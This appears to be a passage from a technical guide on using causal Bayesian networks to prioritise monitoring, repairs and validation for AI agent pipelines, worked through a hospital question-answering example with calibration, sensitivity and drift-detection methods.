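Monitoring is useful only if it changes what somebody does. The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from observing a variable before deciding. Suppose a pharmacist can review an answer before release and would catch any error, and that the harm from a wrong answer equals the effort of 20 reviews. Without monitoring, reviewing every answer is not worthwhile, because the expected harm per answer is 20 × 0.029 = 0.58 reviews, which is less than the one review needed to prevent it. With a monitor on retrieval, the pharmacist could review only the answers for which retrieval failed. The table assumes that each monitor is always right.

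| Monitored variable | Reviews per 1,000 answers | Wrong answers caught | Net benefit, in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (R) | 78 | 18.7 | 296 |
| Input shift (S) | 100 | 16.7 | 234 |
| Routing (M) | 30 | 7.5 | 120 |
| Data fault (D) | 50 | 5.4 | 59 |

Here the observed probabilities are the right ones. For retrieval, the right figure is the 24.0% from the log rather than the 16.5% from deliberate failures, because input shift makes a retrieval failure predict other failures more strongly than it causes them.

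The person or program that responds to the alarm must also be reliable when the alarm goes off. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) compares a cheap automatic test with an independent reviewer. The test can become unreliable when a tool it shares with the agents degrades, while the reviewer costs more but is less affected. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring the error rates of both the workers and the verifier before deciding what to check. It also recommends recording which sources the workers share.

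### A worked example from automated driving

Gansch and colleagues illustrate these measures with two examples of a car's perception system. They constructed the data, so the examples show how the measures behave but are not evidence of how real sensors perform.

In the first example, a camera misses 5.5% of objects. The weather affects both the brightness of the scene and the camera's performance, so it is a common cause. The miss rates below follow from the example's probability tables.

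| Luminance | Miss rate when observed | Miss rate when set |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.2% | 5.8% |
| Medium | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| High | 4.8% | 5.9% |

Bright scenes have the fewest misses, but only because they are usually sunny. In any given weather, medium brightness works best. An engineer who relied on the correlation would add a filter that brightens the pictures, which raises the miss rate to 5.66%. A filter based on the causal effect moves pictures towards medium brightness, mainly by darkening 40% of the bright ones, and lowers the miss rate to 5.39%. The improvement is small because the filter leaves most pictures unchanged and the weather still affects the miss rate.

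The second example has two sensors. Sensor 1 has trouble detecting small or hidden objects, and sensor 2 has trouble with distant objects and in dense traffic. The system combines the two sensors and rarely misses an object unless both miss it. Objects are more likely to be hidden when they are small or traffic is dense.

Gansch and colleagues analysed this system both as a fault tree, with independent conditions, and as a causal network. In the table, Birnbaum importance is in units of one in 10,000. The relative effect is how many times more likely a miss becomes when we set a condition to its worst state instead of its normal one.

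| Condition | Birnbaum, fault tree | Birnbaum, network | Observed worth | Interventional worth | Relative effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic | 2.94 | 3.35 | 4.64 | 4.64 | 9.64 |
| Distant object | 3.92 | 3.52 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 5.36 |
| Hidden object (occlusion) | 3.36 | 4.39 | 2.49 | 1.97 | 3.95 |
| Small object | 3.78 | 3.12 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 2.66 |

Occlusion ranks third by Birnbaum importance in the fault tree but first in the network. The network's figure comes from observing occlusion rather than setting it, so it includes some of the harm that dense traffic does to sensor 2. For the same reason, occlusion ranks above distance by the observed version of risk reduction worth but below it by the interventional version.

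When a variable has more than two states, the ranking also depends on which states are compared. Average traffic causes 1.6 times as many misses as light traffic, but only 0.29 times as many as "any density other than average", because that group includes dense traffic. Gansch and colleagues recommend using a normal state as the reference where one exists.

They also measured path-specific effects, as we did for input shift in the hospital. They used light traffic as the normal state. Dense traffic can affect sensor 2 directly, or affect sensor 1 by hiding objects.

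| Path from dense traffic | Relative effect | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Through sensor 2 | 8.13 | 82% |
| Through occlusion and sensor 1 | 1.19 | 2% |
| Both | 9.64 | 100% |

The single paths account for 84% of the effect. The other 16% occurs only when both paths are active, since the system usually misses an object only if both sensors do. Gansch and colleagues conclude that sensor 2 carries almost all of the effect. That conclusion is right for deciding which sensor to protect from dense traffic, but the 2% understates the role of occlusion, because blocking only that path would remove about 17% of the effect.

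### Why the best pair may not be the two best components

Dense traffic and distance are individually the two strongest conditions in the driving example, and together they make a miss 23.0 times as likely. Dense traffic has a larger effect when paired with a small object (26.4 times as likely) or a hidden object (32.1 times, the highest for any pair). Distance and dense traffic mainly harm the same sensor, so the other sensor still works, but a hidden or small object weakens that other sensor too.

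Repairs follow the opposite pattern in the hospital, because either a retrieval failure or a routing failure can spoil the draft on its own. The table shows the interventional value of perfect repairs.

| Repaired together | Worth |
|---|---|
| Retrieval and routing | 4.20 |
| Retrieval and input shift | 4.16 |
| Input shift and data faults | 3.00 |
| Input shift and routing | 2.28 |
| Retrieval and data faults | 2.26 |
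| Routing and data faults | 1.45 |

Fixing routing alone is worth only 1.19, but routing is the best thing to fix alongside retrieval. Once retrieval works, routing failures are the largest remaining cause of wrong drafts that the team can fix. Fixing data faults adds nothing if retrieval is already perfect, since they do harm only through retrieval. If input shift is eliminated, though, fixing data faults helps more than fixing routing, because routing hardly ever fails on familiar questions.

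The best pair to monitor is also retrieval and routing. Monitoring both would be worth 362 reviews per 1,000 answers, compared with 316 for retrieval and input shift.

In experiments on AI systems, the effects of changing several components sometimes simply add up and sometimes interact. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) removed skill cards, action checks and memory from an agent that solves text-based science tasks. Removing them one at a time lowered the agent's score of 85.2 by 20.2, 14.8 and 14.3 points. Removing all three lowered it by 47.5 points, close to the sum of 49.3. But removing one pair lowered it by 38.7 points, more than the sum of any two single losses. In the image-captioning study by Nushi and colleagues, the three single corrections added 27.5 percentage points in total, and all three together added 29.1. Correcting only the objects in the detector's list produced 69.1% satisfactory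 captions. Correcting the activities as well reduced this to 68.0%, because the language model often could not use the corrected activities.

### Choosing a set under a budget

With four options, the team can calculate the effect of every combination that fits in its available time. Suppose it has four weeks. If it starts with the option that prevents the most wrong answers per week, it halves data faults, which leaves too little time for retrieval, so it halves routing failures next. Together these prevent 4.5 wrong answers per 1,000. Using all four weeks on retrieval prevents 8.1. With eight weeks, the three quicker options together prevent 11.8, and the checker alone prevents 14.5.

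The number of combinations doubles with each option, so larger systems need a shortcut, usually a greedy search that repeatedly adds the option with the largest extra benefit. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) applies a guarantee for this method. If all options cost the same, and each option adds less benefit as the team chooses more of them, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible benefit. Similar guarantees exist for options with different costs, but they require a more careful algorithm than taking the best return first.

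Diminishing returns are not certain, however. Perfect retrieval and perfect routing together prevent 22.1 wrong answers per 1,000, slightly more than the sum of their separate benefits, 20.9. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, point out that monitoring may not have diminishing returns either, because it may take several observations to justify a different action. Suppose a wrong answer did only as much harm as three reviews cost. A retrieval failure alone would not justify a review (3 × 0.240 = 0.72), nor would an unusual question alone (3 × 0.167 = 0.50), but both together would (3 × 0.370 = 1.11). A greedy search would find no value in monitoring either one alone, so it would stop before trying the pair.

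*Sherlock* (2025) uses a rule to place checks in agent workflows. The rule gives priority to the final steps, then the initial steps, then intermediate steps with many inputs. In the hospital, it would check the released answer first, then retrieval and routing, and this order matches the calculation here. The rule is based on where errors arose in a set of benchmarks, and according to the paper, a team can learn a new one for each domain.

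### How errors in the tables change the ranking

Several of the hospital's rankings are close enough for small errors to reverse them. If 12% of questions were unusual instead of 10%, removing input shift would rank above repairing retrieval (2.35 against 2.29), and the order changes at 11.4%. An estimate of P(S) from 1,000 logged runs has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so the team could not be sure which of the two ranks higher. The best pair of repairs is even less certain. If the drafting model's leak probability were 0.033 instead of 0.030, retrieval and input shift would replace retrieval and routing as the best pair.

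An error in one component's table can also change the order of two others. The earlier test with planted errors suggested that the checker misses 63% of errors on unusual questions, not 50%. Using 63% raises the effect of input shift to 0.197 and that of retrieval only to 0.160. Input shift also becomes more worth fixing, although only the checker's table has changed.

To decide which estimates to improve, a team can start with the derivative of P(Y=1) with respect to each table entry, which measures how much the result changes when the entry changes a little. The derivative is 0.154 for P(S) and 0.033 for the checker's miss rate on unusual questions, but the team knows P(S) much more precisely. To account for this, the team can multiply each derivative by the entry's standard deviation. For P(S), this gives 0.154 × 0.0095 = 0.0015. If the team has only its original guess for the miss rate,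 Beta(5, 5), the product is 0.033 × 0.15 = 0.0050. More tests of the checker would therefore improve the estimate of wrong answers more than a longer count of unusual questions would.

This calculation changes one entry at a time, whereas Sobol indices are based on varying all the uncertain entries together. An entry's total index is the share of the result's variance that involves that entry, alone or in combination with others. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli, 2024) compared the two approaches on a network learned from a COVID-19 survey. The rank correlation between the derivatives and the total indices of 55 entries was only 0.46. For another question about the same network, an entry with a derivative of 0.161 had an index below 0.0015. Across eight networks with 11 to 70 variables, calculating the Sobol indices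 took between 0.4 and 13 seconds on average.

They gave every entry the same variance, which would treat a guess as if it were as reliable as a rate measured in thousands of runs. A team should use the Beta distributions from its own estimates instead. It can also draw a full set of tables from these distributions many times, rank the components each time, and report how often each one comes first.

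A team can also start from a target and work out what would have to change to meet it. *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (2012) gives methods for finding such changes within a single table. If the team improved the checker only on unusual questions, it would have to reduce the checker's miss rate on them from 50% to 23% to bring the hospital's rate of released wrong answers below 2%.

### Ranking by position or by counting

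Ranking components by centrality, meaning their position in the graph, is quick but can mislead. The simplest version counts the arrows that touch each variable. In the hospital, S, R and G have three each, M and K have two and D has one, which happens to match the order of their effects on Y. But the count would be the same if a routing failure spoiled 1% of drafts instead of half. It also doesn't show that a perfect checker would prevent every released error.

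In *Node centrality measures are a poor substitute for causal inference*, Dablander and Hinne (2019) tested five centrality measures on simulated causal networks with 10 to 50 variables. They generated data from each network, estimated an undirected graph from the data and compared each variable's centrality with its causal effect. In most settings, choosing the most central variable was no better than choosing at random. In large, dense networks, the correlation between centrality and causal effect became negative because variables at the end of many causal paths looked central. Eigenvector centrality, which gives more weight to connections with other central variables, did much better, but its advantage was less clear when the average strength of the connections was zero.

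These results apply most directly to undirected graphs, and a team that knows which way its data flows can do better. But *ValueFlow* (2026), which studied how changes in one agent's expressed values spread to others, found that simple graph statistics, even with a measure of each agent's susceptibility, left about 88% of the variance unexplained.

Position matters more when the components are alike. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) simulated language-model agents that had to agree on a convention, including some that never changed their choice. Placing these fixed agents at the best-connected positions was the most efficient way to sway the group. The agents in the simulation differed mainly in their connections, whereas a document store, a router and a checker do different jobs.

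Another shortcut is to count faults. *SETA* (2026) alters a system's inputs, counts how often each component's output deviates from a reference run, and converts the counts into shares of the blame. This is quick and requires no probability tables, but a component can get a high count by passing on errors that began elsewhere. The hospital's drafting model is wrong on 71% of familiar questions when retrieval fails and 3.5% when it works, so most of the errors this method would count against the model when retrieval fails would be caused by retrieval.

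## Checking the network before relying on it

The hospital's network predicts that 2.9% of answers will be wrong when they reach a doctor. Before anyone acts on that figure, the team should compare the network with the log and with runs it did not use to build the network. A sensible order is to test the arrows, then the tables, and then the predictions people will use.

### Testing the missing arrows

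Every missing arrow implies an independence that the team can check. The hospital's graph has 8 arrows among 21 pairs of variables, so 13 are missing. Four of these involve Y, and the team can test all four at once by checking whether Y is 1 exactly when G and K are both 1. The other nine each need their own test, such as whether retrieval failures and checker misses are unrelated among questions of the same kind. *Drawing and Analyzing Causal DAGs with DAGitty* (2015) describes free software that lists such tests for any graph. Even if the graph is right, nine independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 37% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

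Suppose the checker reads the retrieved pages and, on familiar questions, misses 40% of errors when retrieval fails and 20% when it works. About 3.5% of answers would then be wrong, but a network without an arrow from R to K would predict 3.0%. A log of 1,000 runs would contain about 44 familiar questions with failed retrieval, enough for the test to reveal the missing arrow roughly four times in five, provided testers have planted errors in the correct drafts.

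Graphs often fail more of these tests on real data than chance would explain. In *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) examined a graph of 39 microservices, made by reversing the arrows of the call graph. It failed 22% of its tests instead of the expected 5%. They therefore compared it with copies with the service names shuffled, and almost none did as well.

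This comparison works only if shuffling the names changes what the graph implies. It does for the hospital, because none of the other 5,039 ways to assign the seven names gives an equivalent graph. But a graph can do better than its shuffled copies and still contain errors. On all three of Eulig and colleagues' real datasets, the method exposed faulty graphs once they had at least half as many errors as true arrows, which would mean four errors in the hospital's graph. The comparison could easily fail to detect a single missing arrow, so the separate tests are still necessary.

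These checks give weaker evidence for a graph learned from the same log, because the algorithm already fitted the arrows to those independences.

### Predicting new runs

The team next compares networks by the log-likelihood of runs it held back when fitting the tables. An irrelevant parent does not improve predictions of new runs on average, so this comparison needs no penalty for complexity. Leaving out the arrow from S to K would lower the log-likelihood of 1,000 new runs by about 20, which is very strong evidence for the arrow.

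A team with a short log can test the network without setting runs aside by predicting each run from the ones before it and then adding that run to the counts. *Bayesian Diagnostics for Chain Event Graphs* (2019) notes that the log probabilities the network assigns to the runs in this way add up to the log marginal likelihood, which can be used to compare two networks directly.

A network can score well overall even if one of its probability tables fits the data badly. *Sensitivity and robustness analysis in Bayesian networks with the bnmonitor R package* (Leonelli, Ramanathan and Wilkerson, 2021) describes software that checks each variable, and then each row of its table. The software measures how surprising the outcomes were, subtracts the surprise expected under the table, and divides by the standard deviation. Values beyond ±1.96 suggest a poor fit. In a medical example with 392 women,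 the network predicted diabetes test results badly for women with low blood glucose and a high body mass index, but well for the other three combinations of glucose and body mass index.

For a two-valued variable with a fixed table, this amounts to comparing the number of failures with the number expected. Routing should fail on 1% of familiar questions. If it fails on 20 out of 900 instead of the expected 9, the result is

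(20 − 9) / √(900 × 0.01 × 0.99) = 3.7,

so that row needs attention. Where the table gives a probability of exactly 0.5, as for the checker on unusual questions, both outcomes are equally surprising and the surprise measure cannot detect an error. Counting failures still works there.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasts are calibrated if 10% of the answers with a forecast risk of 10% turn out to be wrong, and likewise for every other percentage. To calculate the expected calibration error, we sort the runs into groups with similar forecasts, find the gap between forecast and outcome in each group, and average the gaps:

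calibration error = Σ (runs in group / all runs) · |observed share of failures − average forecast|

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise:

Brier score = (1/n) · Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. Suppose the network forecasts the risk of each answer from S and R. It assumes that the checker misses 50% of errors on unusual questions, but the true figure is 63%, as the earlier test with planted errors suggested. In 10,000 runs, we would expect:

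| Question | Retrieval | Runs | Forecast | Wrong answers released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Works | 8,555 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Familiar | Fails | 445 | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| Unusual | Works | 665 | 6.5% | 8.2% |
| Unusual | Fails | 335 | 37.0% | 46.6% |

The network underestimates the risk in the most dangerous group by almost ten percentage points, but that group contains just 3% of the runs, so it hardly affects the average calibration error of 0.004. When failures are rare, the team should look at the whole table, not just the average.

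A low calibration error also does not make a forecast useful. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that always forecasting the average rate is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish one case from another. The Brier score rewards that distinction with a lower score. In this example, always forecasting the average of 3.3% scores 0.0322, and the network scores 0.0250. Correcting the checker's table would lower the network's score only to 0.0247, because a forecast that is wrong by ε adds just ε² to the expected score. A low Brier score therefore does not show good calibration, as Hoessly (2025) warns in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*.

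Brier scores from different systems are not comparable. As *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains, always forecasting the correct base rate b gives a score of b(1 − b). This is 0.25 for events that happen half the time and 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time, even though neither forecast takes any skill.

Calibration error also depends on how the runs are grouped. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that going from 10 to 20 groups changed GPT-5.2's calibration error by up to about 13% of its value, because the model mostly reported a few round numbers. Small groups make the error look larger than it is. If 200 runs each had a true risk of 50% and a forecast near 50%, ten groups of 20 would give a calibration error of about 0.09 by chance. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that this bias becomes negligible only if the number of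 groups grows more slowly than the number of runs, and cites a recommendation to make the number of groups proportional to the cube root of the number of runs. In a small network, each combination of evidence can be its own group, as in the table above.

### Predicting faults that the network has not seen

Graphs in the same equivalence class fit any ordinary log equally well, so none of the tests so far can show that the arrows point the right way. The team can check the arrows by injecting faults. It fits the probability tables without the injected runs, predicts what the faults will do, and compares the predictions with the results of those runs.

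If testers make retrieval fail in 400 randomly chosen runs, the hospital's network predicts about 66 wrong answers, give or take 15. A team that mistook the 24.0% in the log for the effect of retrieval failure would expect 96. Combinations of faults are worth testing too. If testers ask 80 unusual questions while the document store is stale, noisy-OR predicts about 58 retrieval failures. A count below 50 or above 66 would cast doubt on the assumption that the two causes act independently.

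### Beating a simple baseline

A network is worth maintaining only if it predicts failures better than a simpler method. The obvious baseline is the last component's own confidence. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) compared three simple forecasts for agents that state their confidence at every step. For a standard agent on simulated household tasks, the calibration error was 0.306 using the last step, 0.286 using the average and 0.255 using the least confident step. On online shopping tasks, all three errors were between 0.329 and 0.342.

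An agent's stated confidence is a weak baseline for the network to beat. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, it did not consistently beat a forecast that used only the step number. Training can improve it. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), training a small Qwen model's confidence on whether its earlier attempts had eventually succeeded raised AUROC from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. The model mostly learned to recognise tasks on which it would fail, and was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A team with enough labelled runs to build a network also has enough to try this training.

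### Two networks on working agents

Donaldson and colleagues tested a network on agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The planner, the evaluator and the generator each supplied an uncertainty score, and the network treated the answer as failed if any of the three had failed. The generator's score came from asking the model whether its answer was correct. The researchers used 200 questions each from StrategyQA and HotpotQA, two benchmarks that require several steps of reasoning.

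| Benchmark and model | AUROC, generator alone | AUROC, network | Calibration error, generator alone | Calibration error, network | Brier score, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.588 | 0.559 | 0.370 | 0.481 | 0.483 |
| StrategyQA, GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.621 | 0.608 | 0.423 | 0.494 | 0.482 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.699 | 0.716 | 0.250 | 0.138 | 0.202 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.715 | 0.724 | 0.274 | 0.112 | 0.179 |

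The network ranked answers slightly better than the generator on HotpotQA and slightly worse on StrategyQA. With 200 questions, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04, so differences of 0.01 to 0.03 could easily be due to chance. The calibration errors on StrategyQA are too large to be due to chance. Forecasting a 50% risk for every question would have given a Brier score of 0.25, about half the network's.

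The rule explains most of this. Suppose the generator's risk is 0.40 and the other two stages each have a risk of 0.25. If any failed stage makes the answer wrong, the overall risk is

1 − 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.66.

Each extra stage can only raise the predicted risk, even if its score contains no information. On StrategyQA, the planner's and evaluator's scores had AUROCs of 0.41 to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, so including them raised the predicted risk and added noise. The rule also ignores that the generator may recover from a bad plan.

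On HotpotQA the models were wrong much more often, so high forecasts were closer to the truth. The better calibration there may be due more to the difficulty of the questions than to the network. For example, if three quarters of the answers were wrong, always forecasting 75% would give a Brier score of 0.1875, about as good as the network's.

Donaldson and colleagues propose replacing the rule with a noisy-OR that learns how much each stage matters. With a transmission probability of 0.1 for the planner and the evaluator, the risk in the example would fall from 0.66 to 0.43. They also suggest recalibration, which uses separate data to replace each forecast with the failure rate observed after forecasts of that size. This corrects forecasts that are too high overall but hardly changes their order, so it cannot remove the noise from uninformative stages.

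Custers and Aslansefat monitored agents that prepare insurance data, build a model of future claims, and review and explain that model. Their network estimates the probability that the whole workflow succeeds from the probabilities that each language model assigned to its own words. They ran the workflow ten times with each of three small open models, then on 20 datasets they had altered, for example by removing values or adding noise.

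| Model | Successful runs | Network confidence | Confidence on altered data | Altered datasets detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 80% | 73% | 73% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 55% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 60% | 58% | 90% |

The paper's table labels the confidence figures "uncertainty", but higher values mean success is more likely. In a separate test, confidence was 87% when all agents ran with little randomness and 43% when one agent ran with a lot.

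Confidence was lower than the success rate for all three models. The gap for any single model is weak evidence, since eight successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. Across all three models, 25 of the 30 runs succeeded. If the true rate were 63%, the average confidence, at least that many successes would occur less than 2% of the time. The network therefore probably underestimated the chance of success, provided that a successful run means the same thing in both columns. One likely reason is that it requires every final stage to succeed, as in the study by Donaldson and colleagues. Lin and colleagues note that such rules do not hold for agents that retry failed steps.

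A monitor should give lower confidence to the runs that fail, and the gap does not measure whether the network does this. The altered datasets are a better test. The average error of the insurance predictions rose by about a fifth on them, but the network's confidence hardly changed. With Qwen, confidence was slightly higher on the dataset with the most noise in its claims figures (0.607) than on the original data (0.601). Confidence did not need to fall every time, because some alterations were mild and no model could have predicted the added noise. Still, the probabilities of a model's words seem to be poor evidence of whether its data are sound. The workflow with Qwen detected 90% of the altered datasets, so its findings might be better evidence to give the network.

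### Reporting uncertainty about the network

A single figure such as 2.9% should come with a range. The team can draw many sets of tables from the Beta distributions, as it did for the rankings, and calculate the rate of wrong answers for each set. The middle 95% of these rates is a 95% credible interval. If only the checker's miss rate on unusual questions is uncertain, the team's original guess, Beta(5, 5), gives an interval from 1.9% to 3.9%. After the 20 tests with planted errors, the updated distribution, Beta(19, 11), gives 2.8% to 3.9%.

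Trying a range of priors shows how much the result depends on the initial guess. After the 20 tests, someone who started with Beta(2, 8), expecting the checker to miss few errors, would estimate that 3.0% of answers are wrong, while someone who started with Beta(8, 2) would estimate 3.7%. This range leaves out the uncertainty from having only 20 tests, so the team should report both the range and the credible interval. Tunctürk and colleagues make the same distinction for their three-model voter.

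Both kinds of range are too narrow if the team counts repeated runs as independent. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted GPT-5-mini's results as nine web pages instead of 90 readings, the upper estimate of its failure rate rose from 3.6% to 34%.

Neither range covers a mistake in the graph. Suppose the hospital's team omits the arrow from S to K. However many runs it collects, its estimate will approach 2.2% instead of the true 2.9%:

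| Runs in the log | 95% interval without the arrow |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2–3.2% |
| 1,000 | 1.7–2.7% |
| 10,000 | 2.0–2.3% |

The interval narrows with the square root of the number of runs, while the error from the missing arrow stays the same. With 250 runs the interval still contains the true value, but with 1,000 it does not. Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same pattern in the simulations described earlier. When they generated data that matched their model of dependence, the model's limit held in 94–96% of simulations at every sample size.

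The team can guard against this by repeating the calculation with every plausible graph from the bootstrap and reporting the full range of results. It should also score a random sample of released answers directly, since the error rate measured this way does not depend on any graph.

### When the system changes

After a change to one component, the other tables often remain valid, but some need checking:

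| Change | Estimate again | Also check |
|---|---|---|
| New drafting model or prompt | G | K, because the checker may catch the new model's errors less often |
| New checker model or instructions | K | Whether it now shares a model with the drafter |
| New search method or index | R | G, because the new failures may mislead the model more or less |
| New source of documents | D and R | Which questions still count as unusual |
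| New group of users | S | The rows for unusual questions in R, M and K |
| New base model for several components | All their tables | How often they fail together |
| New retry, fallback or reviewer | The arrows and the affected tables | The probability of each new route |

Tunctürk and colleagues suggest repeating the whole assessment whenever a model, a prompt or the mix of uses changes, and using the results to decide whether to release the new version.

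Running the same set of questions every week helps reveal unannounced changes, such as an update to a hosted model. The team also needs a statistical test designed for continuous monitoring of the log, because repeating an ordinary 5% test will eventually produce a false alarm.

One solution is a running product, which Bhardwaj and colleagues use to certify that a system is reliable. It can also be used to detect that a component has got worse. In the network, retrieval fails in 2% of runs when the store is sound and the question is familiar. To detect a rise to 5%, the team starts at 1 and, after each such run, multiplies by 0.05/0.02 = 2.5 if retrieval failed or by 0.95/0.98 ≈ 0.97 if it succeeded. The team investigates if the product reaches 20. If the true failure rate stays at or below 2%, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1/20, however long the team watches.

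If the rate rises to 5%, the check takes about 200 runs on average to raise an alarm. Four failures in a row from the start are enough to trigger one, so the check could have caught the mismatched search index described earlier well before a user complained. The product shrinks during long periods without failures, so the team should restart it regularly and accept a new 5% chance of a false alarm each time.

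### Symptoms and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Two components fail together more often than the graph allows | Missing arrow or common cause | Look for shared models, data or conditions, and add a variable |
| One row fits badly and the rest fit well | A changed component or a wrong noisy-OR assumption | Estimate that row directly, if necessary with injected faults |
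| The network fits the log but mispredicts injected faults | An arrow that points the wrong way, or a hidden common cause | Inject faults into each component separately and redraw the arrows |
| Forecasts rank answers well but are too high | A rule that treats every failed stage as fatal | Learn the transmission probabilities, then recalibrate |
| The last component's confidence predicts failures equally well | Uninformative signals from earlier components | Replace those signals or use the simpler forecast |
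| Confidence stays the same when the inputs are corrupt | Signals that measure fluent wording | Use test results or a reviewer's findings as evidence |
| Forecasts become worse after a particular date | A new version or new users | Find the affected tables and collect new runs |
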